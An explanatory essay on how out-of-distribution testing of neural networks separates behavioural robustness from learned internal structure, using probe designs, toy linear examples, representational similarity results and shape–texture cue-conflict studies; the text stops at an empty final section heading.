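# Telling robustness from learned structure when neural networks are tested on out-of-distribution inputs

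## The question and the designs that try to answer it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets by working through examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing means running the trained network on inputs that were absent or very rare among those examples, such as photographs in an unfamiliar style or questions full of typing errors. An engineer may run these tests to find out whether the network will keep working, while a researcher may hope to use the pattern of successes and failures to infer what the network learned.

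The engineer is asking about behavioural robustness, the degree to which a network's outputs stay correct when its inputs differ from the training data. Counting errors measures this, at least for the inputs tried. The researcher is asking about learned structure, an organisation of the network's internal states or computation that training produced, such as separate directions for separate causes of the data. Error counts are much weaker evidence of learned structure, because a network can fail on an unfamiliar input even though its internal states contained all the information it needed, and two networks can succeed on every input yet differ internally. The question is therefore what a network's success or failure on unfamiliar inputs implies about what it learned.

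### Networks, activations and probes

Neural networks are built from neurons. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neuron as a function σ(w·x + b), which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed, usually nonlinear function σ. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Training requires a set of inputs with their correct outputs and a loss function that measures how far the network's output is from the correct one. Gradient descent then changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. After training, the weights no longer change, but the activations, which are the numbers the neurons produce, differ from input to input.

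Petersen and Zech base the theory of generalisation on an assumed data distribution, a random process that produces both the training examples and every later example. They define generalisation as performance on new examples drawn from that process, which are called in-distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs break the assumption, so a good score on ordinary held-out test data does not guarantee good performance on them.

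To study the inside of a network, researchers record the activations of one layer for many inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines the layer's representation as the table of these activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each row is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. Representational geometry is the arrangement of those points: their distances, directions, subspaces and number of dimensions. Rotating all the points together or renumbering the neurons leaves distances and angles unchanged. For many purposes, researchers therefore treat two representations as equivalent if a rotation turns one into the other.

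A probe is a small model, often linear, that a researcher fits to predict a property from a network's activations. The property might be the position of an object in a picture, or whether a sentence is true. For numerical properties, the usual score is R², the share of the property's variance that the probe accounts for. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and negative values are worse than that.

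A high probe score shows that a probe can read a property from a network's activations, but it does not prove that the network represents the property in an orderly way. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) tests this with inputs generated from two hidden numbers by a fixed random function. It compares an untrained network with one trained to recover the two numbers. Once the layers were about 100 neurons wide, a linear probe read both numbers almost perfectly from either network, but the two networks arranged their activations differently. In networks 1,024 neurons wide, the trained network's activations lay on a nearly flat plane if training included a penalty on large weights, and two directions carried 99.57% of their variance. The untrained network bent the same square of hidden numbers into a saddle, and its top two directions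 carried about 25% of the variance.

### Four designs

Experiments on out-of-distribution inputs differ in what the researcher holds fixed and what they refit, and this choice determines which question the result helps answer.

| Design | Held fixed | Fitted again | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Fixed model, outputs measured | The network | Nothing | Does this network still give correct outputs on the new inputs? |
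| (b) Fixed model, frozen probe | The network and the probe | Nothing | Does a readout fitted on familiar inputs still work on the new ones? |
| (c) Fixed model, refitted probe | The network | The probe | Can any readout of this kind recover the property from this network's activations on the new inputs? |
| (d) New model for each condition | Architecture and training method | The network, and any probe | What does training on this kind of data tend to produce? |

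Designs (a), (b) and (c) are fixed-model tests, in which a researcher gives one trained network different kinds of input without changing its weights. Design (d) is the separate-training design, in which a researcher trains a network from scratch for each data condition and compares the results.

The labels in published work, especially *generalisation*, don't always make clear which design a study uses. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) describes training many image classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with several architectures, learning rates and random seeds. Its measure of "OOD performance" is the accuracy of a new linear classifier, fitted on the features that each network computes for a second dataset with entirely different classes. This is design (c), which measures how useful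 the features are for a new sorting task. It can't measure whether the original classifier can classify unfamiliar pictures correctly, because that classifier has no output for any of the new classes. Although the study trains many networks, it isn't an example of design (d) as defined here, because they all learned from the same data.

It is just as easy to confuse a frozen probe with a refitted one. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) explicitly separate the two in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, a study of how language models represent truth.

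### Two numbers and two training points

A very small example shows how much the designs' results can differ. Each input is a pair (x₁, x₂) in which each number is 1 or −1, and the correct output is x₁. The training data contain only (1, 1) and (−1, −1). In these coupled inputs, x₁ and x₂ always agree, so either one gives the correct output. The test uses all four combinations of signs, which decouples the two numbers.

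The simplest network for this task is a single linear layer that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It should output 1 on (1, 1) and −1 on (−1, −1). The first point requires w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the second requires −(w₁ + w₂) = −1, which is the same condition. Infinitely many pairs of weights meet it, including (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (7, −6).

Gradient descent picks one of them. The average squared error over the two training points is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², and its slope is the same in w₁ as in w₂, so every step changes both weights by the same amount. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the weights go to (0.2, 0.2), then (0.32, 0.32), then about (0.39, 0.39), and settle at (0.5, 0.5). Of all the weights that fit the data, this pair has the smallest norm, that is, the smallest sum of squares. Petersen and Zech prove more generally that, with small enough steps and no penalty on the weights, gradient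 descent on a linear model approaches the minimum-norm solution plus whatever part of the starting weights lies in directions that the training inputs leave unconstrained. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) also shows that starting weights alone can steer the result to the minimum-norm solution, with no explicit penalty. A tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well is called an inductive bias.

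Under design (a), the finished layer correctly outputs 1 on (1, 1) and −1 on (−1, −1). On the decoupled inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1), it outputs 0 when the correct answers are 1 and −1, which is a clear behavioural failure.

Design (d) trains the same kind of layer from scratch on all four points. The average squared error is then (w₁ − 1)² + w₂², which has a single minimum at (1, 0). Gradient descent reaches it from any starting weights, and the new layer is correct on every input. So the architecture can compute x₁, and the first layer failed because its training data never separated x₁ from x₂. But the new layer's success is not evidence about what the first layer learned. The first layer still has weights (0.5, 0.5) and still outputs 0 on (1, −1).

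Probing requires a hidden layer, so consider two slightly larger networks with weights set by hand. Network A has two hidden neurons, one holding x₁ and the other x₂, and its output layer copies the first and ignores the second. Its hidden layer is a small example of what later sections call a factored representation, which tracks each hidden cause in its own subspace. Network B has a single hidden neuron, which holds x₁, and its output layer copies it. Both networks output x₁ on every input, so both get a perfect score under design (a), which cannot distinguish them.

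Suppose a researcher tests whether either network represents x₂ by fitting a minimum-norm linear probe for x₂ on the activations for the two training inputs. The scores are as follows.

| R² of a linear probe for x₂ | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted and tested on the two training inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Frozen, tested on all four inputs | 0.5 | −1 |
| Frozen, tested on the two decoupled inputs only | 0 | −3 |
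| Refitted on all four inputs | 1 | 0 |

(With four points there is nothing to hold out. A real study would fit the probe on some of the new inputs and score it on others.)

The probe succeeds on both networks on the training inputs, even though B has no separate representation of x₂, because the coupling means that x₁ perfectly predicts x₂. A probe can therefore score highly on coupled data even when the network has discarded the property altogether.

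The frozen probe then fails on both, for opposite reasons. In B there is nothing to find: the probe reports x₁, which has the wrong sign whenever the two numbers disagree. In A the second hidden neuron holds x₂ exactly, and a probe that read only that neuron would have fitted the training activations perfectly and transferred perfectly too. The minimum-norm probe landed on (0.5, 0.5) instead, for just the reason that the single layer did earlier. Its failure is a fact about how the probe was fitted on coupled data at least as much as a fact about network A. (The 0.5 for A over all four inputs is also flattering, since half of those inputs are the ones that the researcher used to fit the probe.)

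Refitting the probe distinguishes A from B. On the four test inputs, a new linear probe reads x₂ perfectly from A and recovers nothing about it from B. A nonlinear probe would do no better on B, because x₁ carries no information about x₂ once the coupling is gone. This result shows only that A holds x₂ in a form that a linear probe can read, and A's output doesn't depend on x₂ at all.

The coupled layer fails while its freshly trained twin succeeds, and the frozen probe fails on A while the refitted one succeeds. These results are all correct, and they contradict each other only if we assume that all four designs measure whether the network learned x₁ and x₂.

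### The same disagreement in a robot controller

Real networks also show this pattern. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) ran all three fixed-model designs on Pi0, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. They trained it further on sequences of simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and mixed in stored examples of earlier tasks to keep it from forgetting them. Then they tested it again on the earlier tasks, in their original form and with seven kinds of change, including different lighting, a moved camera and a reworded instruction.

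In the original scenes, the model's success rate on earlier tasks barely changed after further training, with an average drop between −0.036 and 0.026 across four suites of tasks (a negative drop is an improvement). In the altered scenes, success started lower and the average drop was between 0.16 and 0.48. Success there often fell to about zero after training on one or two more tasks. This comparison is design (a), and on its own it might lead someone to conclude that later training had erased what the model needed for altered scenes.

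The probe results complicate that reading. Ruiz and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict the position of the object the arm was handling. Probes fitted on the original scenes did badly on the altered ones, with a median R² of −1.32 on the features that combine vision and language and −3.33 on those closer to the arm's movements. Refitting the probes on the altered scenes recovered much of the lost accuracy in most cases, though they generally remained less accurate than the original probes were on the original scenes. Across the model's saved versions and tasks, the original probes applied to the altered scenes had the worst results of these three conditions in 92.9% of cases. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the information is still accessible but misaligned with the original readout, which would put Pi0 nearer to network A than to network B.

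That seems a fair reading of the probes. It is less clear that misalignment explains the arm's failures, and the authors call their representational analysis correlational. Kutluozen and colleagues also point out that the camera images contain the object's position, so a linear probe may recover it from a rich enough set of features whether or not training organised anything around it. The refitted probe is therefore strong evidence that the information was not completely lost, but only weak evidence for any particular structure.

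*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, using probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on other tasks transfer poorly, especially to datasets with longer answers, but linear probes trained and tested within a single dataset can still do well.

### One network, or what training tends to produce

The robot study is also limited, as its authors admit, because it used only one model, one training scheme, and one random seed. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The results therefore describe one particular network, and more runs of the same training are needed to test whether they would recur.

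The terms used here come from *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), which distinguishes the artifact, meaning the particular trained model a researcher tested, from the procedure that produced it (the architecture, training data, method of choosing starting weights and loss function). Most published work on BERT, a widely used language model, had relied on a few released copies, so its conclusions strictly applied only to those artifacts. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new copies that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. Each took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips, which partly explains why so many studies use only one.

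The two-number example shows how testing a single trained network can mislead. If the single layer starts from weights (a, b) instead of (0, 0) and is trained on the two coupled points, its final output on (1, −1) is exactly a − b, because gradient descent never changes the difference w₁ − w₂. A layer that starts at (0.5, −0.5) ends at (1, 0) and gets all four test inputs right, even though nothing in the data favors x₁. When the starting weights are drawn at random around zero, one layer's result on (1, −1) therefore reflects the draw. A researcher who trains a few hundred such layers can see that the training procedure fixes w₁ + w₂ at 1 and leaves the difference to chance.

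Some features of larger networks recur across training runs and others don't. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) examines a "block structure", a long stretch of neighbouring layers with very similar representations. In the very wide and very deep networks it compares, this structure appeared with every random seed, but the representations inside the block differed greatly between seeds. A description of what one network's block represents therefore doesn't carry over to networks trained from other seeds, although the tendency to form a block does.

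Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found a comparable split in the Pythia family of language models. He looked for attention heads (components that draw information from other positions in a text) that attend mainly to the immediately preceding token (a word or piece of a word). Across four model sizes, with nine random seeds each, these heads tended to emerge at around 1,000 training steps and developed in a strikingly regular way. Their position in the network varied considerably more. One Pythia model would therefore have been a decent guide to when these heads emerge in the others, but a poor guide to where.

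Each of the four designs can give evidence about a particular trained network (the artifact) or about the procedure that produced it. For example, a fixed-model test gives evidence about the procedure if it is run on 25 retrained copies. Training one network on coupled data and another on independent data follows the separate-training design, but it compares only two artifacts, and any difference between them may come from the data or from their different starting weights.

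## Why the same behaviour can rest on different internal structure

Networks A and B in the two-number example give the same outputs from different hidden layers. Theorists call a network's internals non-identifiable when its outputs don't determine them. Some of the freedom this leaves is trivial. Renumbering the neurons in a layer, and moving their outgoing weights with them, changes nothing of interest. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't affect the network's output. The important question is how much freedom remains beyond such cases, and whether good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs removes any of it.

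### A network simple enough to solve completely

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answer this for a two-layer linear network, ŷ = W₂W₁x. The matrix W₁ turns an input x into hidden activations h = W₁x, and the matrix W₂, called the readout, turns h into the output. Two linear layers can't compute anything that one linear layer can't, but this network has a hidden layer and is simple enough that they can describe every pair of matrices that reaches the lowest possible training error. The description holds for any training data and any training method, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output.

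Different weights can produce the same output because the second layer can undo an invertible change to the first. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations from h to Qh, but the output is still W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x.

For example, suppose W₁ copies its two input numbers into two hidden neurons and W₂ adds them up. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have hidden activations at right angles, and the output is 1 for both. Now let Q add the second hidden number to the first. The hidden activations become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. The new readout, W₂Q⁻¹, reads only the first hidden neuron, so both outputs are still 1. A researcher who compared the hidden layers would find the two inputs unrelated in one network and similar in the other, although both networks compute the same function.

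Researchers often summarise a hidden layer by its representational similarity matrix, which lists the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. Rotating the activations does not change this matrix, but stretching or shearing them generally does. Braun and colleagues ask when the training data determine the matrix. They distinguish four classes of solution by what the weights minimise besides the training error.

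A network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output is enough to show all four. Its output is c(ax₁ + bx₂), and its training data is a single input, (2, 0), with correct output 2. Fitting this example requires ca = 1, but b can take any value. In the table, ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M, and X is the matrix of training inputs.

| Class of solution | Also minimises | Weights in the example | Similarity matrix (here one number, (2a)²) | Output on the new input (0, 1) |
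|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing else | Any a except 0, c = 1/a, any b | Any positive number | Any number |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Any a except 0, c = 1/a, b = 0 | Any positive number | 0 |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | a ≈ 0.71, c ≈ 1.41, any b | 2 | Any number |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | a = 1, c = 1, b = 0 | 4 | 0 |

(Flipping the signs of all three weights gives an equally good solution in every row.)

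Least-squares solutions all give the same output on the new input but can have different similarity matrices, while minimum-representation-norm solutions all have the same similarity matrix but can give different outputs on the new input. The general theorems show the same pattern for larger networks, so the training data can determine a network's internal geometry without determining its behaviour on unseen inputs, and vice versa.

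Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data determine its similarity matrix, as in the two minimum-norm classes. They call it task-agnostic if different weights that fit the data can produce different matrices. Part of the difference comes from input directions that vary in the training data but don't help predict the output. General and least-squares solutions can carry these directions into the hidden layer, as long as the readout cancels any interference, whereas minimum-norm solutions drop them. In the two-number example, network A holds x₂ without using it. When the training data include all four inputs, A is a least-squares solution, but only network B also has the minimum weight norm.

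To show how little the task-agnostic classes constrain hidden activations, Braun and colleagues used a task with 16 items, each represented by random numbers, and 31 outputs that place the item in a hierarchy (a pea is alive and a plant, but not a bird). They found weights that solve the task and whose hidden activations form the shape of an elephant when plotted. In the minimum-representation-norm solutions, two items have more similar hidden activations the closer they are in the hierarchy. In the minimum-weight-norm solutions, the similarities depend on both the hierarchy and the statistics of the random inputs. Even in these two classes, the activations of individual neurons look arbitrary, because rotating the hidden layer gives another solution in the same class.

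### Which kinds of robustness constrain the hidden layer

Two of the most natural robustness tests don't rule out a network with an elephant in its hidden layer, even though such a network sounds fragile.

Braun and colleagues show that when independent random noise of variance σ² is added to every input number, the expected loss is (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² plus a constant that depends only on the training data. The least-squares solutions minimise this loss. But the loss depends on the weights only through their product W₂W₁, which stays the same when W₁ becomes QW₁ and W₂ becomes W₂Q⁻¹. A network can therefore be as robust to input noise as any network that fits the data equally well, and still have almost any hidden geometry.

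Braun and colleagues find a similar result for generalisation. They take a second dataset, from the same distribution as the training data or a different one, and ask which solutions to the first task have the lowest error on it. This condition again restricts only the product W₂W₁. In this kind of network, then, low error on out-of-distribution inputs places no task-specific constraint on the hidden layer, and error on the second dataset cannot be inferred from the hidden activations on the training data.

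With noise in the weights, by contrast, an error in a readout weight is multiplied by a hidden activation before it reaches the output, and an error in a first-layer weight is multiplied by a readout weight. If the noise is suitably scaled, the expected loss therefore grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the quantity that defines the minimum-representation-norm class. In the small example with b = 0, the network computes the same function at a ≈ 0.71 and c ≈ 1.41 as at a = 10 and c = 0.1, but this sum is 4 in the first case and about 400 in the second. Only minimum-representation-norm solutions are optimally robust to this noise, and their representations are task-specific.

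Ordinary out-of-distribution tests change the inputs and leave the weights alone, so they don't measure robustness to weight noise, which is the kind that constrains the representation. Robustness to weight noise also doesn't guarantee good behaviour on new inputs, because the minimum-representation-norm solutions still allow any value of b, and so any output on (0, 1).

Separately trained networks often resemble each other, and Braun and colleagues suggest that one reason may be pressure to be robust to weight noise, including from training methods that favour small weights. They call this an inductive bias rather than a general principle.

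### Do nonlinear networks have the same freedom?

Fully describing the solutions is infeasible even for two-layer nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, starting from small weights, which tends to produce task-specific representations. They then altered a trained network until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted label of every training image the same.

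Keeping the labels is a fairly loose requirement, because the network's confidence in them can change. Braun and colleagues therefore also made four alterations that leave the outputs on the training images exactly as they were:

- they scaled up each neuron's incoming weights and scaled down its outgoing weights to match;
- they added neurons with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero;
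- they duplicated neurons and halved the outgoing weights of both copies;
- they changed the first-layer weights in input directions that the training images never occupy. (A pixel that is black in every training image would give one such direction.)

The altered networks were compared with the originals, using eight random starts. Noise in the images did extra damage only to the networks with changes in unoccupied input directions. Noise in the weights did extra damage to the other three kinds, though less to those with duplicated neurons, where the noise partly averages out. With almost no noise, none of the alterations raised the error on test images.

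These results agree with the linear theory and show that very different representations can support the same behaviour in a nonlinear network. They give little evidence of how often training produces unusual representations, because Braun and colleagues made every altered network by deliberately changing a trained one and didn't study why gradient descent reaches one solution rather than another.

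Some evidence suggests that ordinary training reaches varied solutions. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, on strings of balanced brackets such as "[()]". The textbook method for this task keeps a stack of open brackets and closes the most recent one first. Earlier researchers had found attention patterns that resembled this stack. Wen and colleagues, however, found that networks with at least 97% accuracy varied widely in their attention patterns, and that most didn't match the stack.

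Wen and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a simplified two-layer transformer can make optimal predictions at every length only if the internal effects of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket cancel, because a completed pair has no bearing on what comes next. Trained networks whose attention came closer to meeting this requirement also tended to generalise better. But many attention patterns meet it, including one that spreads attention evenly over all positions. Behaviour can therefore be good evidence for one internal property while leaving open whether the network has the property a researcher set out to find.

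*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes datasets designed to give several features the same role in the computation while varying their other properties. As the title indicates, the representations that trained networks learn are still biased towards some features.

### What the training data leave undecided

The freedom in the last column of the table has a general form. For every solution in Braun and colleagues' analysis, the network's overall map is

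W₂W₁ = W* + ZPᵤ

where W* is the least-squares map, Z is an arbitrary matrix, and Pᵤ picks out the part of an input that lies in directions absent from all training inputs. On the training data, Pᵤx is always zero, so Z has no effect on the training error. On an input with a component in one of those directions, Z can make the output anything. The data can't settle the matter, so the starting weights and other inductive biases do, as they did for the difference w₁ − w₂ in the two-number example.

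Training data does constrain a network's output on some out-of-distribution inputs. In the one-neuron example, the input (20, 0) is ten times larger than anything in training, but every solution outputs 20 on it because it lies in the direction that the training data covered. This guarantee is specific to linear networks. A nonlinear network that agrees with the correct function at (2, 0) may differ from it at (20, 0).

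Nonlinear networks can also go wrong on new combinations of familiar values. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) argues that the training loss alone can't provably separate solutions that generalise compositionally, meaning that they handle new combinations of familiar parts, from solutions that don't. Its smallest example has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct output is (x₁ XOR x₂) XOR x₃, where XOR (exclusive or) gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they agree. The network is trained on six of the eight possible combinations and tested on the other two, 100 and 110.

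Both test inputs combine x₁ = 1 with x₃ = 0, which never happens in training. A function could therefore fit all six training examples by outputting x₂ whenever x₃ is 0 and the correct answer whenever x₃ is 1, but it would get both test inputs wrong. Li trained an ordinary fully connected network 25 times, and every run had 100% accuracy on the training examples and 0% on the test inputs.

He then changed the architecture so that one module received only x₁ and x₂, and a second received the first's result and x₃. He also added noise to the intermediate result and a penalty on its size, which together push the first module towards using as few distinct values as the task allows. All 25 of these networks got both test inputs right. Without the noise and penalty, accuracy on the test inputs returned to 0%, even though the modules still matched the structure of the task.

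The compression matters because the pair x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 appears in training only with x₃ = 1. If the first module gives this pair its own intermediate value, the second module has never received that value together with x₃ = 0, so training doesn't determine its output. If the first module instead gives (1, 0) the same value as (0, 1), the second module has already learned from (0, 1) what to output when x₃ = 0.

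Li proves that a suitable architecture, together with intermediate values that are neither ambiguous nor redundant on the training data, guarantees correct answers on the new combinations. The proof links learned structure to robust behaviour, but it gives much less support for inferring that structure from correct answers, because a network could answer particular test inputs correctly without it. Li points out that a network might start with weights that are correct everywhere. The experiment also uses only two test inputs and an operation on which networks are known to extrapolate badly, so its stark percentages aren't typical of larger tasks.

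### When outputs almost agree

Even thorough behavioural tests may not determine a network's internal structure. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for a broad family of models that includes standard classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. These models turn an input x into a vector f(x), called its embedding, and assign each possible label or next word y a vector g(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), so y is more probable when g(y) has a larger dot product with f(x).

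If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every label on every possible input, and the first model's vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear transformation maps one model's embeddings to the other's. Nielsen and colleagues review and prove this known result. It is consistent with Braun and colleagues' analysis because the transformation has the same freedom as their matrix Q and can change distances and angles. The result covers only the final embeddings, not the earlier layers.

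The guarantee no longer holds when the probabilities are only almost the same. The usual measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation relates the two sets of embeddings.

Their construction makes a second model by shuffling the label vectors of the first, so labels that were neighbours in the first may be far apart in the second. It then moves each input's embedding to keep it closest to the vector for the same label. As the label vectors grow longer, both models put nearly all the probability on that label. The arrangement of the other labels still differs between the models but hardly affects the outputs. Two classifiers can therefore both come arbitrarily close to zero training loss even though their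 embeddings are far from linearly equivalent.

Nielsen and colleagues report that some classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 have similar accuracy but substantially different representations. They also define a stricter distance between output distributions and prove that models close by this measure have similar representations. On artificial data, wider networks tended to be closer by this measure and to have more similar representations. The details of a model's output probabilities can therefore carry information about its internals that accuracy and even average divergence don't measure. Tests that record only whether the top answer was correct discard most of this information.

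### Two meanings of "function"

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. Braun and colleagues conclude that networks can have representational similarity without functional similarity. The two results are about different things, so they don't contradict each other, although they appear to.

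Braun and colleagues define a network's function as the map it computes from inputs to outputs. Two networks with the same first layer W₁ have identical hidden activations. If one has the readout W₂ and the other has −W₂, their outputs have opposite signs, so they compute different functions from the same representation.

Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar with respect to a task if neither contains information about the correct answer that the other lacks. They explicitly allow the networks' existing readouts to give different answers, and require only that perfect readouts would agree. By this definition, the networks with readouts W₂ and −W₂ are functionally similar, because a new readout could extract the same information from either.

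Of the four designs, measuring the outputs of a fixed model corresponds to Braun and colleagues' meaning, and refitting a probe is closer to Almudévar and Ortega's. Both groups agree that the same behaviour doesn't require the same representation.

They also use "representation" differently. Almudévar and Ortega's basic definition counts two representations as similar if they contain the same information about the input, however they arrange it. Any invertible matrix Q preserves that information, so the hidden activations h and Qh are similar by this definition even when their similarity matrices are not. Almudévar and Ortega then add a version that limits which transformations a comparison may use. For example, a comparison that allows only rotations can distinguish representations that an unrestricted linear map would match perfectly. They also prove that allowing more transformations never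 lowers the similarity score.

Whether two representations satisfy the definition also depends on the inputs. Networks A and B contain the same information on the coupled training inputs but not on the decoupled, out-of-distribution ones.

Almudévar and Ortega tested their account on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image classifiers. They measured functional similarity by model stitching, which meant fitting a map from one network's layer into another network and using the second network's readout to complete the task. When representational similarity was close to perfect, the stitched network almost always kept more than 95% of the second network's accuracy. But many pairs with low representational similarity also reached this level. The results often depended on which network was mapped into the other, because one layer may keep information that the other has discarded. The tests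 compared only networks of the same broad type and included no transformers.

This affects how much we can learn from any single similarity score. Linear predictivity, for instance, measures how well a linear map from one network's activations predicts another's. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, this score depended more on the class of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. Correlations between similarity matrices were stable for task-specific representations but fluctuated unpredictably when they involved task-agnostic ones. A frozen linear probe also failed quickly as the hidden layer drifted, even though the network's outputs stayed the same.

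Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared several similarity measures on 35 image models to find which best separated families of models with different architectures or training methods. They scored separation by the gap between average similarity within families and between families, relative to the spread of the scores. Representational similarity analysis, which compares the pattern of distances between inputs, scored 3.95, and a closely related measure called linear centred kernel alignment scored 3.91. Linear predictivity separated the families less well, as expected, because it is a more permissive comparison. The two geometric measures are therefore more useful for identifying a model's architecture or training method, but this doesn't make them better evidence that two models compute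 the same thing.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a nonlinear example, using small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour values. Running the network at every position produces the picture, which shows its behaviour on every input. The same procedure turns each hidden neuron's activations into an image, so a researcher can see each step in how the network builds the picture.

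One set of networks came from Picbreeder, an earlier experiment in open-ended evolution, a search without a single fixed target. Its algorithm started with small networks and changed their connections and neuron types as well as their weights, so later networks could build on regularities already present in earlier ones. Kumar and colleagues converted these networks into ordinary layered ones without changing the computation. For comparison, they used conventional gradient descent to train networks to reproduce the same finished pictures, including one of a skull.

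The evolved and conventionally trained networks produced matching pictures, but their hidden neurons differed. Kumar and colleagues describe the conventionally trained networks as *fractured*, meaning that separate parts of the network handle what could have been one shared concept, such as the symmetry of a face. They also describe them as *entangled*, meaning that features that should vary independently affect each other. The evolved networks came much closer to using one component for each regularity and keeping unrelated components apart.

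When Kumar and colleagues swept individual weights through a range of values, the evolved networks were far better at varying underlying concepts in the picture. As in Braun and colleagues' theory, changing the weights exposed a difference that was not visible in the original outputs. However, Braun and colleagues test whether the outputs stay correct, while Kumar and colleagues test whether they change in an orderly way. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly describes the case as one in which two representations agree on observed data but disagree under intervention.

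The comparison is good evidence that identical behaviour doesn't imply similar internals, but weaker evidence about why these networks differ. The evolved and trained networks had different histories, and only the trained ones had a fixed picture to copy, so the comparison can't isolate gradient descent as the cause, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that it does. They expect the same disorder from other methods that pursue a single fixed objective, and think a more open-ended use of gradient descent might avoid much of it.

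The result may also not extend fully to large models, which have to handle vast numbers of different inputs and might benefit more from reusing components. Kumar and colleagues offer their picture networks only as an analogy for large language models, and they expect some readers to question whether the disorder matters at all. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) argues that unified structure can emerge under some conditions, but that fragmentation is the default because training usually finds a patchwork solution first and there is little pressure to replace it once predictions are good enough.

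Kumar and colleagues argue that fractured representations should hurt generalisation most where training data are sparse, because a network may fail to apply a rule there that it applies correctly elsewhere. This is their most important claim for out-of-distribution testing, but it is still a conjecture. Comparing the matching skulls can't test it, because the picture already shows each network's output at every position in the frame, which leaves no unfamiliar input on which the two networks' outputs could differ.

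## Testing one trained model's behaviour on shifted and conflicting inputs

Most networks, unlike the skull networks, can receive far more inputs than their training covered. A researcher can therefore test them on inputs for which different solutions to the same training data give different outputs, such as (1, −1) in the two-number example.

A cue-conflict test applies this idea to real networks. The researcher takes two features that agreed throughout training, makes them disagree, and checks which one the output follows. This is a form of design (a), which measures only a fixed model's outputs.

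### Cat shapes with elephant skin

The best-known case concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image classifiers that apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. Many are trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where an object's shape and surface texture normally indicate the same class. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested which of the two the networks use. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, which keep the outline but lose the texture, and the gap was even wider on drawings of edges. But these pictures look unlike any photograph, so the networks might have failed for reasons unrelated to texture.

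Geirhos and colleagues therefore made pictures that keep both cues but make them conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with elephant skin. They started with 160 objects and 48 textures from 16 everyday categories, and all four networks in the study classified every one of these source images correctly. This gave 1,200 images whose shape and texture came from different categories. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of the 16 categories.

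The scoring counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture. Among those answers, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard CNN, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. Because answers that match neither cue are excluded, a shape bias of 22% doesn't mean that ResNet-50 recognised the shape in 22% of the images. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

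The networks showed less texture bias when the images with conflicting shape and texture were made by cutting textures to fit an object's silhouette instead of by style transfer.

### Retraining on repainted pictures

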